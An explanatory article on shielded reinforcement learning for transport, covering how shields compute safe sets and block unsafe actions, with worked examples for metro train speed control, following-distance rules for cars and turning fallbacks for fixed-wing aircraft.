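# Shielded reinforcement learning in transport: from train speed control to cars and aircraft

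## What is a shield, and how does it keep a learning controller safe?

A shield is a program that sits between a learning controller and the machine it controls. It checks each action against a model of the machine and its surroundings, and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to harm. The controller learns by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Researchers have used shields in simulation to stop trains that learn to drive themselves from exceeding the speed limit.

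The word "shield" comes from computer science, where Roderick Bloem and others proposed in 2015 attaching a shield to any program that responds continually to inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to learning controllers in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) and presented the framework at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018.

### Why a penalty is not enough

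At each step, an RL controller receives the current state (for a car, say, its position, speed and heading), picks an action, and gets back a new state and a numerical reward. Its rule for picking actions is called its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which specifies a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The controller starts without those probabilities and has to learn what its actions do by trying them.

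Subtracting reward for every crash leaves two safety problems. During training, the controller has to crash to receive the penalty. After training, the policy can still favour a risky route because it maximises average reward. Suppose arrival adds 1 to the reward, a collision subtracts 1 and each step subtracts 0.01. A shortcut with a 2% risk of collision then lowers the average reward by 0.04, because a collision also forfeits the reward for arrival. A detour of five extra steps lowers it by 0.05, so the best policy takes the shortcut.

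In experiments, penalties alone did not stop controllers from acting unsafely. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller to cross a grid with slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for falling into the lava. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable average reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive round a block, with a penalty for hitting a wall, and the unshielded car was still crashing when the simulation ended. Raising the penalty does not always help. In one of their grid worlds, the unshielded controller never earned as much reward with large penalties as it did with ordinary ones.

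### The two inputs

To build a shield, an engineer has to supply a safety property and a safety model.

A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as "the drone never hits a building". It can also involve time, as in "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". Any breach of a safety property can be proved from a finite record of events. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety property, because however long the drone has been circling, it might still arrive.

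The safety model describes what each action can lead to. It can be much coarser than the environment the controller learns in, because it only has to include features relevant to the safety property. For a drone flying among buildings, the model must include position and wind but can omit air temperature and the delivery address.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Their model gives only ranges for the flow, with up to 2 litres a second entering while the valve is open and between 0 and 1 litre a second leaving. The valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds. From these rules, the synthesis program derives a shield that stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit is not in the specification. The program finds it by looking ahead, since 6 more litres could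 flow in before the valve may close again.

### Calculating the safe set

A shield has to look ahead because harm can become unavoidable before it happens. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. The shield therefore needs the safe set, the states from which harm can always be avoided, whatever the surroundings do within the limits of the safety model. Game theorists call this set the winning region because the calculation treats the surroundings as an opponent trying to cause a crash.

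*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation with a delivery drone on a grid of cells, where a south-west wind can push the drone off course. In a simplified version, columns run from 1 in the west to 5 in the east, and rows from A in the south to D in the north. A building fills all four rows of column 5, and the air north of row D is free. The drone can fly one cell north or one cell east. The wind either has no effect or diverts it to the cell diagonally north-east.

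The algorithm first marks the unsafe states, which here are the four cells of the building. It then marks every cell from which the wind could push the drone into a marked cell, whichever available action the drone takes.

The first round rules out 4A, because a gust can carry the drone into 5B if it flies north, and it hits the building with or without a gust if it flies east. The same is true of 4B and 4C. Cell 4D remains, because flying north leads to free air above the building whether or not there is a gust.

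The second round repeats the test against the enlarged set. From 3A, flying north can end in 4B and flying east ends in 4A or 4B, both now marked, so the algorithm marks 3A. It also marks 3B. The third round adds 2A. The fourth round adds nothing, because from 1A the drone can fly north and end up in 1B or 2B, both unmarked. The algorithm then stops, and the unmarked cells are the safe set. The table gives the round in which each unsafe cell was marked.

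| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | safe | safe | safe | safe | building |
| C | safe | safe | safe | round 1 | building |
| B | safe | safe | round 2 | round 1 | building |
| A | safe | round 3 | round 2 | round 1 | building |

The shield allows an action only if every outcome possible under the model lies in the safe set. In 1B the drone may fly either way. In 2B it may fly north but not east, even though the building is still three columns away. Every safe cell has at least one allowed action, so a drone that starts in the safe set and obeys the rule never leaves it.

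Computing the shield takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, and is done before training starts. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle models with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that such a shield is as permissive as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the safety model, that action could lead to a violation whatever the controller did next. A vague model therefore makes the shield stricter, because many environments are consistent with it.

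### Before or after the choice

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of the safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the controller's choice and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

Pre-shielding leaves the decision with the learner, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms do. Post-shielding works with any controller, even one that is already trained. However, it complicates learning, because when the shield replaces the controller's chosen action, the reward belongs to the replacement. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action carried out. Another remedy is to have the controller rank several actions and let the shield pick the first safe one. In one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, the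 learner found the best path only with a post-shield that used a ranking of three actions and did not penalize corrected choices.

The shield has to stay on even after the controller has learned which actions get corrected. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may remain in the controller's final policy even if it receives a penalty for each intervention. Without a penalty, nothing in training discourages these actions.

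When a post-shield rejects an action, the action that replaces it is called the fallback. Pranger and Könighofer list three choices: a fixed action such as braking, the available action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the controller rates highest. The machine also needs a fallback if it ends up outside the safe set, where no action passes the test. In that case, Könighofer and colleagues suggest braking, landing or the least dangerous action.

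A shield can work well when its model is right. Könighofer and colleagues tested one with two drones, and the calculation assumed that the second drone was trying to ram the first. The shielded learner never had a collision, in training or afterwards, and mastered the delivery in a fraction of the time the unshielded one took. The speed-up makes sense because the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone. But Könighofer and colleagues also point out that a restrictive shield can slow learning down by keeping the controller away from experience it could use.

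### Accepting a small risk

A shield that allows no risk can be useless, because sensors sometimes fail. If the calculation lets the opponent break every sensor at will, no action in any state counts as safe. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the calculated risk of harm within a set number of steps, the horizon *h*, is at most a threshold *ε*. The horizon has to be finite because an event with a small fixed chance at every step is certain to happen eventually.

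The calculation replaces the malicious wind with a probable one. Write *x*(*s*, *h*) for the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from state *s* within *h* steps. It is 1 for unsafe states and, at *h* = 0, it is 0 for all others. Otherwise

*x*(*s*, *h*) = min over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *x*(*s*′, *h* − 1),

where *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′. The sum after the minimum is the risk of one particular action, on the assumption that the controller takes the safest course from then on. The shield compares that sum with *ε*.

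If the gust in the simplified grid has a probability of 5%, the best plan from cell 4A is to fly north three times past the building, which fails with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. From 3A, flying north fails with probability 0.7%, compared with 14% for flying east. With *ε* = 0.05 and a horizon of three steps or more, the shield lets the drone fly north from 3A, a cell that the absolute shield ruled out.

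Könighofer and colleagues used the same 5% in an experiment with a horizon of 20 steps. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the buildings. With *ε* = 0, it flew the long way round. With *ε* at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them, and it learned faster and earned more reward than in the other two cases. Collisions during training became rarer as *ε* fell.

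The threshold limits the risk of each decision, not the total risk, and the risks add up. Könighofer and colleagues show this with a chain of four states. In each one, the controller can take a harmless action or one with a 10% chance of disaster, and the total risk is supposed to stay at 10%. The shield allows the dangerous action in the first state because the controller could behave perfectly afterwards. It allows the action in each later state for the same reason, so a controller that takes it every time has a total risk of 34%.

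Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that when some risk is permitted, no shield design can always allow every acceptable policy and block every unacceptable one. For example, a coin toss might send a vehicle down one of two roads, each with a safe exit and a fatal one, with a permitted total risk of 50%. A policy that takes the fatal exit on only one of the roads is within the limit, but a policy that takes it on both is not. When the vehicle is on the left road, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the right, so it must either block some acceptable policies or let an unacceptable one through. Heck and colleagues construct shields of both kinds. The strict one, which is designed for the worst case on the road not taken, keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their tests it allowed no more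 than a shield that permits only the safest action every time.

### What the guarantee is relative to

Even an absolute shield guarantees safety only inside its model, a limit that Könighofer and colleagues stress repeatedly. If the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will let the controller enter it. For example, a shield that keeps a car out of every state labelled "collision" cannot ensure that the camera software recognises a pedestrian. The same limit appears in the game that Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm solves. The controller wins automatically as soon as the surroundings do something that the model excludes, so the proof of safety does not cover such cases. How often real vehicles leave their models, and by how much, has to be determined empirically.

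### The same idea under other names

Aviation engineers use the term run-time assurance for placing a monitor and a trusted backup controller around a primary controller that nobody has been able to verify. Hobbs and colleagues note that RL researchers often call such a mechanism a shield when it operates during training. Control engineers usually call it a safety filter, which *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines by three parts: a fallback, a monitor and a rule for intervening. Safety filters mostly deal with continuous positions and speeds, so they replace the table of cells with a function that is zero or above in the safe set. One such function is the control barrier function. At each control cycle, the fixed interval at which a new command is due, a filter that uses one computes the safe command closest to the one the controller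 proposed, so its corrections are smooth. Filters based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for calculating the largest possible safe set, typically switch to the fallback at the edge of that set, which can make the machine jerk back and forth there. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "action masking" for what a pre-shield does, and "action replacement" or "action projection" for what a post-shield does.

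## How does a shield control a train's speed, and how well has it worked?

A train is one of the easiest vehicles to shield because it moves along a single line, its brakes have a known strength, and the signalling system supplies the speed limits and the point where the train must stop. The safety model needs little more than the train's position and speed, and a short formula replaces the table of cells that the drone needed.

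### The braking rule

Take a train at position *x* with speed *v* that must stop by a point *e* farther along the track. Railway engineers call *e* the end of the train's movement authority. If full braking slows the train at a constant rate *B*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*B*) to stop. The safe set therefore consists of all positions and speeds for which

*x* + *v*²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe a shield built on this condition for a train that can either brake at rate *B* or accelerate at rate *A*. The controller issues a new command once per control cycle, which lasts at most *T* seconds. It may always brake. Acceleration needs a check, because the command stands until the next cycle. By then the train has travelled *vT* + *AT*²/2 and its speed has risen to *v* + *AT*, and it must still be able to stop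 from there. The shield therefore lets the train accelerate only if

*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*,

and otherwise it overrides the controller and brakes.

Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), *A* and *B* are both 1 m/s², and a cycle lasts 0.2 seconds. If the train brakes at once, it stops in 20²/2 = 200 metres. If it accelerates for one more cycle, it covers 4.02 metres, reaches 20.2 m/s and then needs 204.02 metres to stop, a total of 208.04 metres. The controller may therefore accelerate with 210 metres left, but with 205 metres left the shield brakes. With 195 metres left, the train will overrun the stopping point even if it brakes at once.

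The proof that the rule works is short. Under full braking, each metre travelled shortens the remaining braking distance by one metre, so the sum *x* + *v*²/(2*B*) stays the same and a safe train remains safe. Under acceleration the sum grows, but the check has already ruled out its exceeding *e* by the end of the cycle. A cycle that begins in the safe set therefore ends there. Feng and colleagues write this argument in a logic for machines that combine digital decisions with continuous motion, so engineers can verify each step with proof software. The same proof covers every position and speed, and every positive value of *A*, *B* and *T*.

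The shield handles speed limits the same way. If the limit drops to *w* at point *e*, a train travelling at *v* must start braking at least (*v*² − *w*²)/(2*B*) before *e*. At the braking rate above, slowing from 20 to 15 m/s takes 87.5 metres. Calculating these distances requires knowing *B*, and Feng and colleagues also design shields that estimate the brakes' response or the track's slope during the journey.

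Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of shielding is that it needs a safety model. Railways largely have such a model already, because their safety equipment uses one.

### What automatic train protection already does

Automatic train protection is an independent system that brakes a train if it exceeds its permitted speed or distance. Xie and Yang (2025) describe how it works in *A review of artificial intelligence in train driving and control*. Trackside equipment sends details of the line, temporary speed restrictions and the position of the train ahead to an on-board computer, which combines them with the train's braking rate to calculate a protection curve. The computer continually compares the train's speed with this curve. If the train is too fast, the system sounds an alarm, then applies the service brakes, then the emergency brakes. Railway standards typically require such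 systems to reach Safety Integrity Level 4, the highest level in the European standard EN 50128.

A separate system, automatic train operation, runs under this protection. It accelerates the train, holds its speed and stops it at the platform. A learning controller would do this job. If its commands would take the train over the speed limit, automatic train protection would brake, much like a post-shield whose only fallback is braking. A metro therefore does not need a second shield to prevent overspeeding accidents.

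Zhao (2023), in *How to ensure a safe control strategy?*, gives a more modest reason for using a shield. Because the driving system and the protection system are independent, a good driving system should be comfortable and efficient and also trigger the protection as rarely as possible. Emergency braking is safe, but it is unpleasant for passengers and delays the train. A shield inside the driving system can correct a bad command earlier and more gently, so the expected benefit is fewer emergency interventions.

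### How SSA-DRL replaces an unsafe command

Zhao's method, SSA-DRL (Shield-Searching-Additional deep reinforcement learning), adds a post-shield, a search procedure and a second neural network to an ordinary learning controller. "Deep" means that the controller is a neural network.

The post-shield follows the design of Alshiekh and colleagues. It starts from a rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In Zhao's example, the line has a limit of 120 km/h and the train can accelerate, coast or brake. The rule keeps the speed between 1 and 119 km/h and requires the train to coast between accelerating and braking. The upper limit is written G(speed < 119), where G means "always". The example only covers travel between stations, because a train that must always exceed 1 km/h can't stop at a platform. In the experiments, the controller has a finer choice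 of commands, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full power.

When the shield rejects a command, there are usually several safe replacements, and they differ in how much time and energy they cost. Always braking would waste both. SSA-DRL compares the candidates with a search tree:

1. It simulates one step for each safe action.
2. From each resulting state, the controller's own network proposes several further actions, and the shield removes the unsafe ones.
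3. The procedure repeats until the next training update, which comes every five steps. Looking farther ahead would be misleading, because the network may choose differently after the update.
4. The program deletes branches that end early for lack of a safe action. It then scores each remaining action by its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the average score of the branches that follow.
5. The action with the highest score replaces the rejected command.

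The second network is meant to make the controller less reliant on corrections. A separate memory stores the complete journeys that earned the most reward, including any replacement actions, and the second network learns to imitate the actions in them. After training, it can take over the driving.

The reward depends on energy use, deviation from the timetable and sudden changes in acceleration. The shield enforces only the speed rule, so the controller can trade punctuality against energy use, and this affects the results.

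### The test on Chengdu's line 17

Zhao tested SSA-DRL in a simulation of line 17 of the Chengdu metro, on eight stretches of track in both directions. The simulated train weighed 337.8 tonnes and could accelerate or brake at up to 1.2 m/s². Zhao built one version with soft actor-critic (SAC) and another with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), two standard learning algorithms, and compared both with controllers that had a plain post-shield.

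The trained SSA-DRL controllers never exceeded the speed limit on any of the sixteen runs. A shield should achieve this in a simulator, where the train responds as the model predicts. The result does not show how often a real train would speed.

The two kinds of shielding differ in how often the shield intervenes. The table gives the average number of interventions per journey, calculated from Zhao's figures for the sixteen runs.

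| Algorithm and protection | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with a plain shield | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SAC with SSA-DRL | 17.7 | 0.1 |
| DDPG with a plain shield | 50.7 | 60.5 |
| DDPG with SSA-DRL | 24.2 | 9.6 |

SSA-DRL needed fewer interventions than the plain shield in every comparison, although two were close to ties. On one run, the trained DDPG controller still needed 18.6 interventions per journey, against 18.8 with the plain shield. The SAC version needed far fewer, averaging no more than 0.34 on any run.

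The shield inside the driving system makes these interventions. Zhao did not simulate how often automatic train protection would have had to brake the train, so the practical benefit, fewer emergency interventions, is an inference from the absence of overspeeding.

### Does a controller come to depend on its shield?

In the table's plain-shield rows, the controller needed more corrections after training than during it in 24 of 32 cases. This suggests a problem, because a controller that was learning to avoid unsafe commands should need fewer corrections after training, especially as the training average includes its early attempts, when it had learned little.

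Another of Zhao's tests suggests why. To find out how many interventions a useless controller would cause, Zhao ran one that always demanded full power. Such a train can still complete its journey, because the shield slows it down whenever it is about to break the speed limit. Zhao recorded this count for fourteen of the sixteen runs. In ten of them, the count for the DDPG controller trained with a plain shield was within 10% of it, including four where the two were identical. On one run, both controllers needed 38 interventions. These similar counts suggest that the trained controller had learned little more than to accelerate and let the shield hold the speed down, though they do not prove that the two drove in the same way.

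This is reasonable to learn if corrections carry no penalty. Pranger and Könighofer see it as a benefit that a shielded learner can concentrate on its task without having to discover by trial and error how to avoid danger. But the learner may then never learn to avoid danger itself. Zhao makes the same complaint about post-shields in general, which replace every unsafe action before the controller can experience its consequences.

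The results for SSA-DRL show that training can reduce a controller's dependence on its shield. With SAC, the trained controller needed about one correction in eleven journeys. Zhao's comparison does not isolate the cause, since SSA-DRL adds both the search tree and the second network. The drop in corrections during training probably comes from the search tree, because the second network does not control the train at that stage. Corrections nearly disappeared after training, which fits the second network's purpose of imitating journeys that already include them.

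At one correction in eleven journeys, the controller still needs the shield. But a controller that rarely needs correcting is safer if the shield fails. It also saves computing time, which is Zhao's main concern. If finding a safe replacement command takes longer than a control cycle, the train won't receive it in time.

On a desktop computer, most calculations in Zhao's test took less than 0.02 seconds, and the largest share took less than 0.005 seconds. These times are well within the usual control cycle of 0.2 seconds on a real train. However, a real-time system also needs a limit on the slowest calculation, which a distribution of typical times does not provide. The simulated controller also seems to have made decisions less often than a real one would. On a run scheduled to take 276 seconds, it could take at most 165 steps, whereas a 0.2-second cycle would require 1,380.

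### Energy, punctuality and unfamiliar track

Zhao also reports that SSA-DRL uses less energy than the existing operating plan, and the savings look very large. On the first run, the SAC version used 29 kilowatt-hours instead of 52, but it took an average of 136 seconds for a journey scheduled to take 86. A train that is allowed to arrive late can run more slowly and coast for longer, so part of the energy saving comes from the longer journey time.

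Trains arrived late on average in 30 of the 32 cases, and the mean delay was about 14 seconds with either algorithm. In five cases, the average delay exceeded the 30-second margin that Zhao allowed. These delays occurred because punctuality was part of the reward, where saving energy can outweigh it.

Late arrivals do not explain all of the savings. On one run, the SAC version arrived within a second of the timetable and used 14 kilowatt-hours instead of 48. But the simulated figure subtracts energy recovered during braking, while the reference figure does not, because Zhao had no real data on recovered energy. The reference figures for the last three stretches also look doubtful, because all three are 63 kilowatt-hours in one direction and 48 in the other, although the scheduled times range from 105 to 172 seconds. The size of the real saving is therefore unknown.

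Zhao also tested whether the trained networks could drive on track they had not seen. He ran the networks trained on the eighth stretch on the other seven. On the third stretch, the DDPG version took 1,147 seconds for a journey scheduled to take 276. The SAC version needed no interventions in its seven runs, but three of them took about twice the scheduled time.

A speed shield cannot prevent these slow journeys, because a train that crawls for nineteen minutes never breaks the speed limit. Shields of this kind enforce only safety properties, and "the train eventually arrives" is not one. Zhao counts eight of the fourteen transfers as successful but concedes that the experiment was not rigorous. The criterion was lenient, requiring only a completed journey and far fewer interventions than for the controller stuck at full power. One of the successes had 39 interventions, compared with 60 for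 the stuck controller.

Zhao also disturbed the controller's commands at random to imitate errors in carrying them out. The resulting speed curves kept almost the same shape as the originals, with a correlation above 0.985. This is only weak evidence of safety, because a curve can have the right shape and still rise above the limit at one point.

All of these figures come from Zhao's preprint. The peer-reviewed version is *Autonomous Operations With a Safe Reinforcement Learning Approach for Urban Rail Transit* (Zhao, Xun and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract describes the same four-part design and sixteen runs, and states that the method meets speed and schedule constraints. It gives no numbers for energy, delays or interventions, so the preprint's figures can't be checked against it. The claim about schedules is hard to reconcile with the delays in the preprint, unless the trains were more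 punctual in the later experiments.

### Other shields for trains

SSA-DRL grew out of Shield SARSA, which Zhao, Xun and two others developed for high-speed trains. Shield SARSA adds a shield to SARSA, an early RL algorithm that learns a value for each combination of state and action and updates it from the action the controller takes next. According to Zhao, Shield SARSA plans an energy-efficient speed profile that stays within the speed limit. Planning a profile is easier for a shield than driving, because the program can finish its calculations before the train departs. Zhao cites Shield SARSA as evidence that a rule for the train's behaviour and a rule for safety can together protect a train, and SSA-DRL applies this idea to choosing commands as the train moves.

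A method called S-PPO corrects unsafe actions more simply. It is based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning algorithm that assigns a probability to each action. The train has four actions: full power, cruising, coasting and full braking. If the controller picks one that would take the train above the speed curve set by automatic train protection, the program deletes that action, rescales the probabilities of the others and draws again. This favours actions to which the controller already gave a high probability, and it needs no search tree. The protection curve already allows for braking distance, so the program needs to check only the next short piece of track.

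S-PPO was tested in a simulation of a 1,975-metre stretch of the Beijing metro's Yizhuang line. With the best of three reward designs, S-PPO used 21.13 kilowatt-hours and ordinary PPO used 22.32, a saving of about 5%. Both finished within a tenth of a second of the planned time. The saving is much smaller than those reported for SSA-DRL, but it is more credible because neither controller saved energy by arriving late and both energy figures came from the same simulation.

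The S-PPO experiment also gives evidence on whether a controller comes to depend on its shield. Across 5,000 training journeys, the controller chose an unsafe action at most five times in 44% of journeys, compared with 12% for ordinary PPO, which was only penalised for such choices. The shield's corrections therefore did not stop the controller from learning to choose more safely, but it still needed them, as it made between six and ten unsafe choices in just over half of its journeys. The results may differ from those for Zhao's plain shield because the two shields choose replacement actions differently, but the experiments also used different algorithms, tracks and sets of actions, so the cause is uncertain.

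These methods mostly treat the speed limit as fixed in advance. *Tracking interval control for urban rail trains based on safe reinforcement learning* (2024) addresses the distance between trains, with the aim of running more trains on the same line without reducing safety. In the braking rule, *e* then moves with the train ahead, so the shield must account for the speed and braking of both trains.

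## What changes when the method moves from rails to roads and the air?

The shield for trains relies on the railway for a stopping point, which the signalling system supplies, and for a safe fallback, since a train that brakes fully is safe once it has stopped. Cars receive no such stopping point, and aeroplanes can't stop in mid-air. The table compares the three settings.

| | Rail | Road | Air |
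|---|---|---|---|
| Directions of movement | Along the track | Along and across the road | Forwards, sideways, up and down |
| Who else moves, and do they obey a signal? | Other trains, which follow the signalling | Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who usually obey signals and traffic law | Other aircraft, many of them directed by controllers |
| How the vehicle knows its free space | The signalling system supplies the limit | Its own sensors, plus predictions about other road users | Terrain maps, controllers' instructions and detection of nearby aircraft |
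| Fallback | Full braking | Braking, sometimes with steering | Hovering for a multi-rotor drone; a turn, climb or circle for an aeroplane |
| Independent protection | Automatic train protection, which brakes the train | Emergency braking in many cars, which depends on the car's own sensors | Collision-avoidance systems, some of which only advise the pilot |

Most of the difficulty on roads falls in the free-space row. A train is given its limit, but a car has to work one out from what its sensors detect and what other people might do next. Aviation lies in between. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) explains that air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by directing them along safe paths, and that collision-avoidance systems add warnings or recommended actions.

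The collision-avoidance system on commercial aircraft has less authority than automatic train protection. As *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes, it monitors the surrounding airspace without ground equipment, warns the pilot and recommends a manoeuvre. A different system on military jets commands the manoeuvre itself when it predicts a collision with the ground.

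### The braking rule carries over

A car that follows another car can use almost the same rule as a train. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua derived the car's version at Mobileye, a developer of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It is part of their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical driving rules meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash.

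Suppose the front car travels at speed *v*<sub>f</sub> and suddenly brakes at rate *F*, the hardest braking that the rule allows for. The rear car travels at *v*<sub>r</sub> and takes up to *ρ* seconds to respond. In the worst case it spends that time accelerating at its maximum rate *A*, and only then brakes at rate *B*. The distances are as follows:

1. The front car travels *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*F*) before it stops.
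2. During the response time, the rear car travels *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + *Aρ*²/2 and reaches a speed of *v*<sub>r</sub> + *Aρ*.
3. The rear car then travels another (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *Aρ*)²/(2*B*) before it stops.

The rear car stops short of the front car if the initial gap *d* satisfies

*d* > *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + *Aρ*²/2 + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *Aρ*)²/(2*B*) − *v*<sub>f</sub>²/(2*F*).

If the right-hand side is negative, any gap is enough. The first three terms match the train rule, except that the response time replaces the control cycle. The last term is new because a car must stop before the point where the car ahead would come to rest, while a train must stop before a fixed point *e*.

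This compares only the final positions, so the proof must also exclude a collision while both cars are still moving. RSS assumes that *B* is smaller than *F*. If the cars have the same speed at any point after the rear car starts braking, the front car slows down faster from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the rule covers both.

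Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 15.25 metres before braking and 120.1 metres while braking, whereas the front car stops in 56.25 metres. The safe gap is the difference between the two cars' total distances, about 79 metres, which the rear car would cover in 2.6 seconds at its initial speed.

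A faster response would shorten the gap only a little. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values with the same acceleration and braking rates but a response time of 0.3 seconds, which give a gap of 70 metres. Harder braking would shorten it far more. If the rear car also braked at 8 m/s², 19 metres would be enough.

A shield enforces the rule by letting the controller drive as long as the gap is safe. Once the gap becomes too short, the car must begin braking within the response time, at rate *B* or harder, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof methods carry over too. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verified the following-distance rule with KeYmaera X, the same proof software that Feng and colleagues suggest for the train rule.

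When there are several other cars nearby, RSS can treat each one separately. Each car sets a limit on acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. To handle bends, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure a car's position along the lane and its position across the lane as a fraction of the lane's width. This lets the calculation treat a curved road as straight.

Other situations need new formulas. If two cars approach each other in the same lane, the gap between them must cover both stopping distances. At 20 m/s each, with the same response time and acceleration as before and both braking at 4 m/s², they need 131 metres, compared with 40 metres for one car following the other under the earlier assumptions. Crossings and cars cutting in require further rules, each with its own proof. Hasuo considers the number of scenarios huge, and suggests using the rules that exist and leaving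 the rest to the main controller. Such a shield gives no guarantee in situations its rules don't cover.

### Stopping may not be safe

A train that has stopped can usually stay where it is, because the signalling keeps the next train away. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway to avoid something ahead may be hit from behind.

Harder braking makes a rear-end collision more likely. Suppose a driver follows the shielded car at 30 m/s with a gap of 45 metres and takes one second to react. If the shielded car brakes at 8 m/s², the driver behind must brake at 6.3 m/s² or more to avoid a collision, compared with about 3.5 m/s² if the shielded car brakes at 4 m/s². A gentle fallback protects the car behind but requires the 79-metre gap ahead instead of 19 metres. On a railway, the shield can apply the brakes fully because no train is following closely.

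RSS makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose this rule partly for a mathematical reason. If a car had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time, and checking each neighbour separately would no longer work. The proof therefore covers collisions the car would cause, but not every collision in which its passengers could be hurt.

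A better fallback for a car might end somewhere other than its own lane. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a design that pairs every planned trajectory with a fail-safe one. A checking program predicts all the places other road users could occupy in the worst case, and accepts the plan only if the fail-safe trajectory avoids them. The fail-safe trajectory could lead to the hard shoulder if there is one. Hasuo also points to work that lets the car swerve as well as brake. This makes the rule more permissive, but it requires more assumptions about other drivers because a swerve needs free space in the next lane.

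### An aeroplane needs a fallback that it can keep up

Some aircraft can stop as a train can, although they must use energy to stay in place. Singletary and colleagues gave a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, a fallback that stops it inside a permitted box of airspace. In an outdoor test, it stopped from over 100 km/h without crossing the boundary.

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its fallback must be a manoeuvre that it can continue, such as a circle. The size of the circle follows from the forces in a level turn. When the aircraft banks at an angle *φ*, the vertical part of the lift supports its weight *mg* and the horizontal part supplies the force *mV*²/*R* that bends its path, where *V* is the speed and *R* the radius. Dividing the second by the first gives tan *φ* = *V*²/(*gR*), and therefore

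*R* = *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*).

An aeroplane flying at 100 m/s and banked at 30 degrees turns with a radius of 10,000/(9.81 × 0.577), or about 1.8 kilometres, and takes nearly two minutes to complete a full circle. At 60 degrees the radius falls to about 590 metres, but the wings must then produce lift equal to twice the aircraft's weight, and everyone on board feels twice as heavy. Doubling the speed at the same bank quadruples the radius. An aeroplane therefore needs a large free area, and the shield has to intervene while the obstacle is still far away.

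The fallback also determines which states count as safe. Singletary and colleagues used a level 180-degree turn as the fallback for their F-16, to the left or right, whichever was shorter. Their program simulates the turn from the current state and checks that the aircraft breaks no limit on the way and ends in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. The train rule applies the same test with full braking as the fallback, but uses a short formula instead of a simulation. Testing a single fallback is much easier than calculating the full safe set for an aircraft, but it is conservative. If the aircraft has no room to turn but could climb over the obstacle, the program still counts its state as unsafe.

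After a half-turn, the aircraft flies away from one boundary but may later reach another. Flying in a complete circle avoids this problem. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) proves that a model of a fixed-wing aircraft can stay on a level circle indefinitely without crossing the boundary, provided the circle's centre is far enough away. Lim, Achermann and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles*, use the same property to check only one lap for obstacles, since if that lap is clear, every later lap is too. Any state from which a clear path leads to such a circle is therefore safe.

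Lim and colleagues measured how often a safe circle exists in mountains. Their model aircraft had a turning radius of 67 metres and had to stay between 50 and 120 metres from the terrain. They examined three areas of the Swiss Alps, each about 12 by 7.5 kilometres. A safe circle existed at 77% of positions around Sargans, 79% in the Dischma Valley and 73% at the Gotthard Pass. The method compares heights over the whole disc inside the circle, not just along its edge, so it may reject some circles that are safe.

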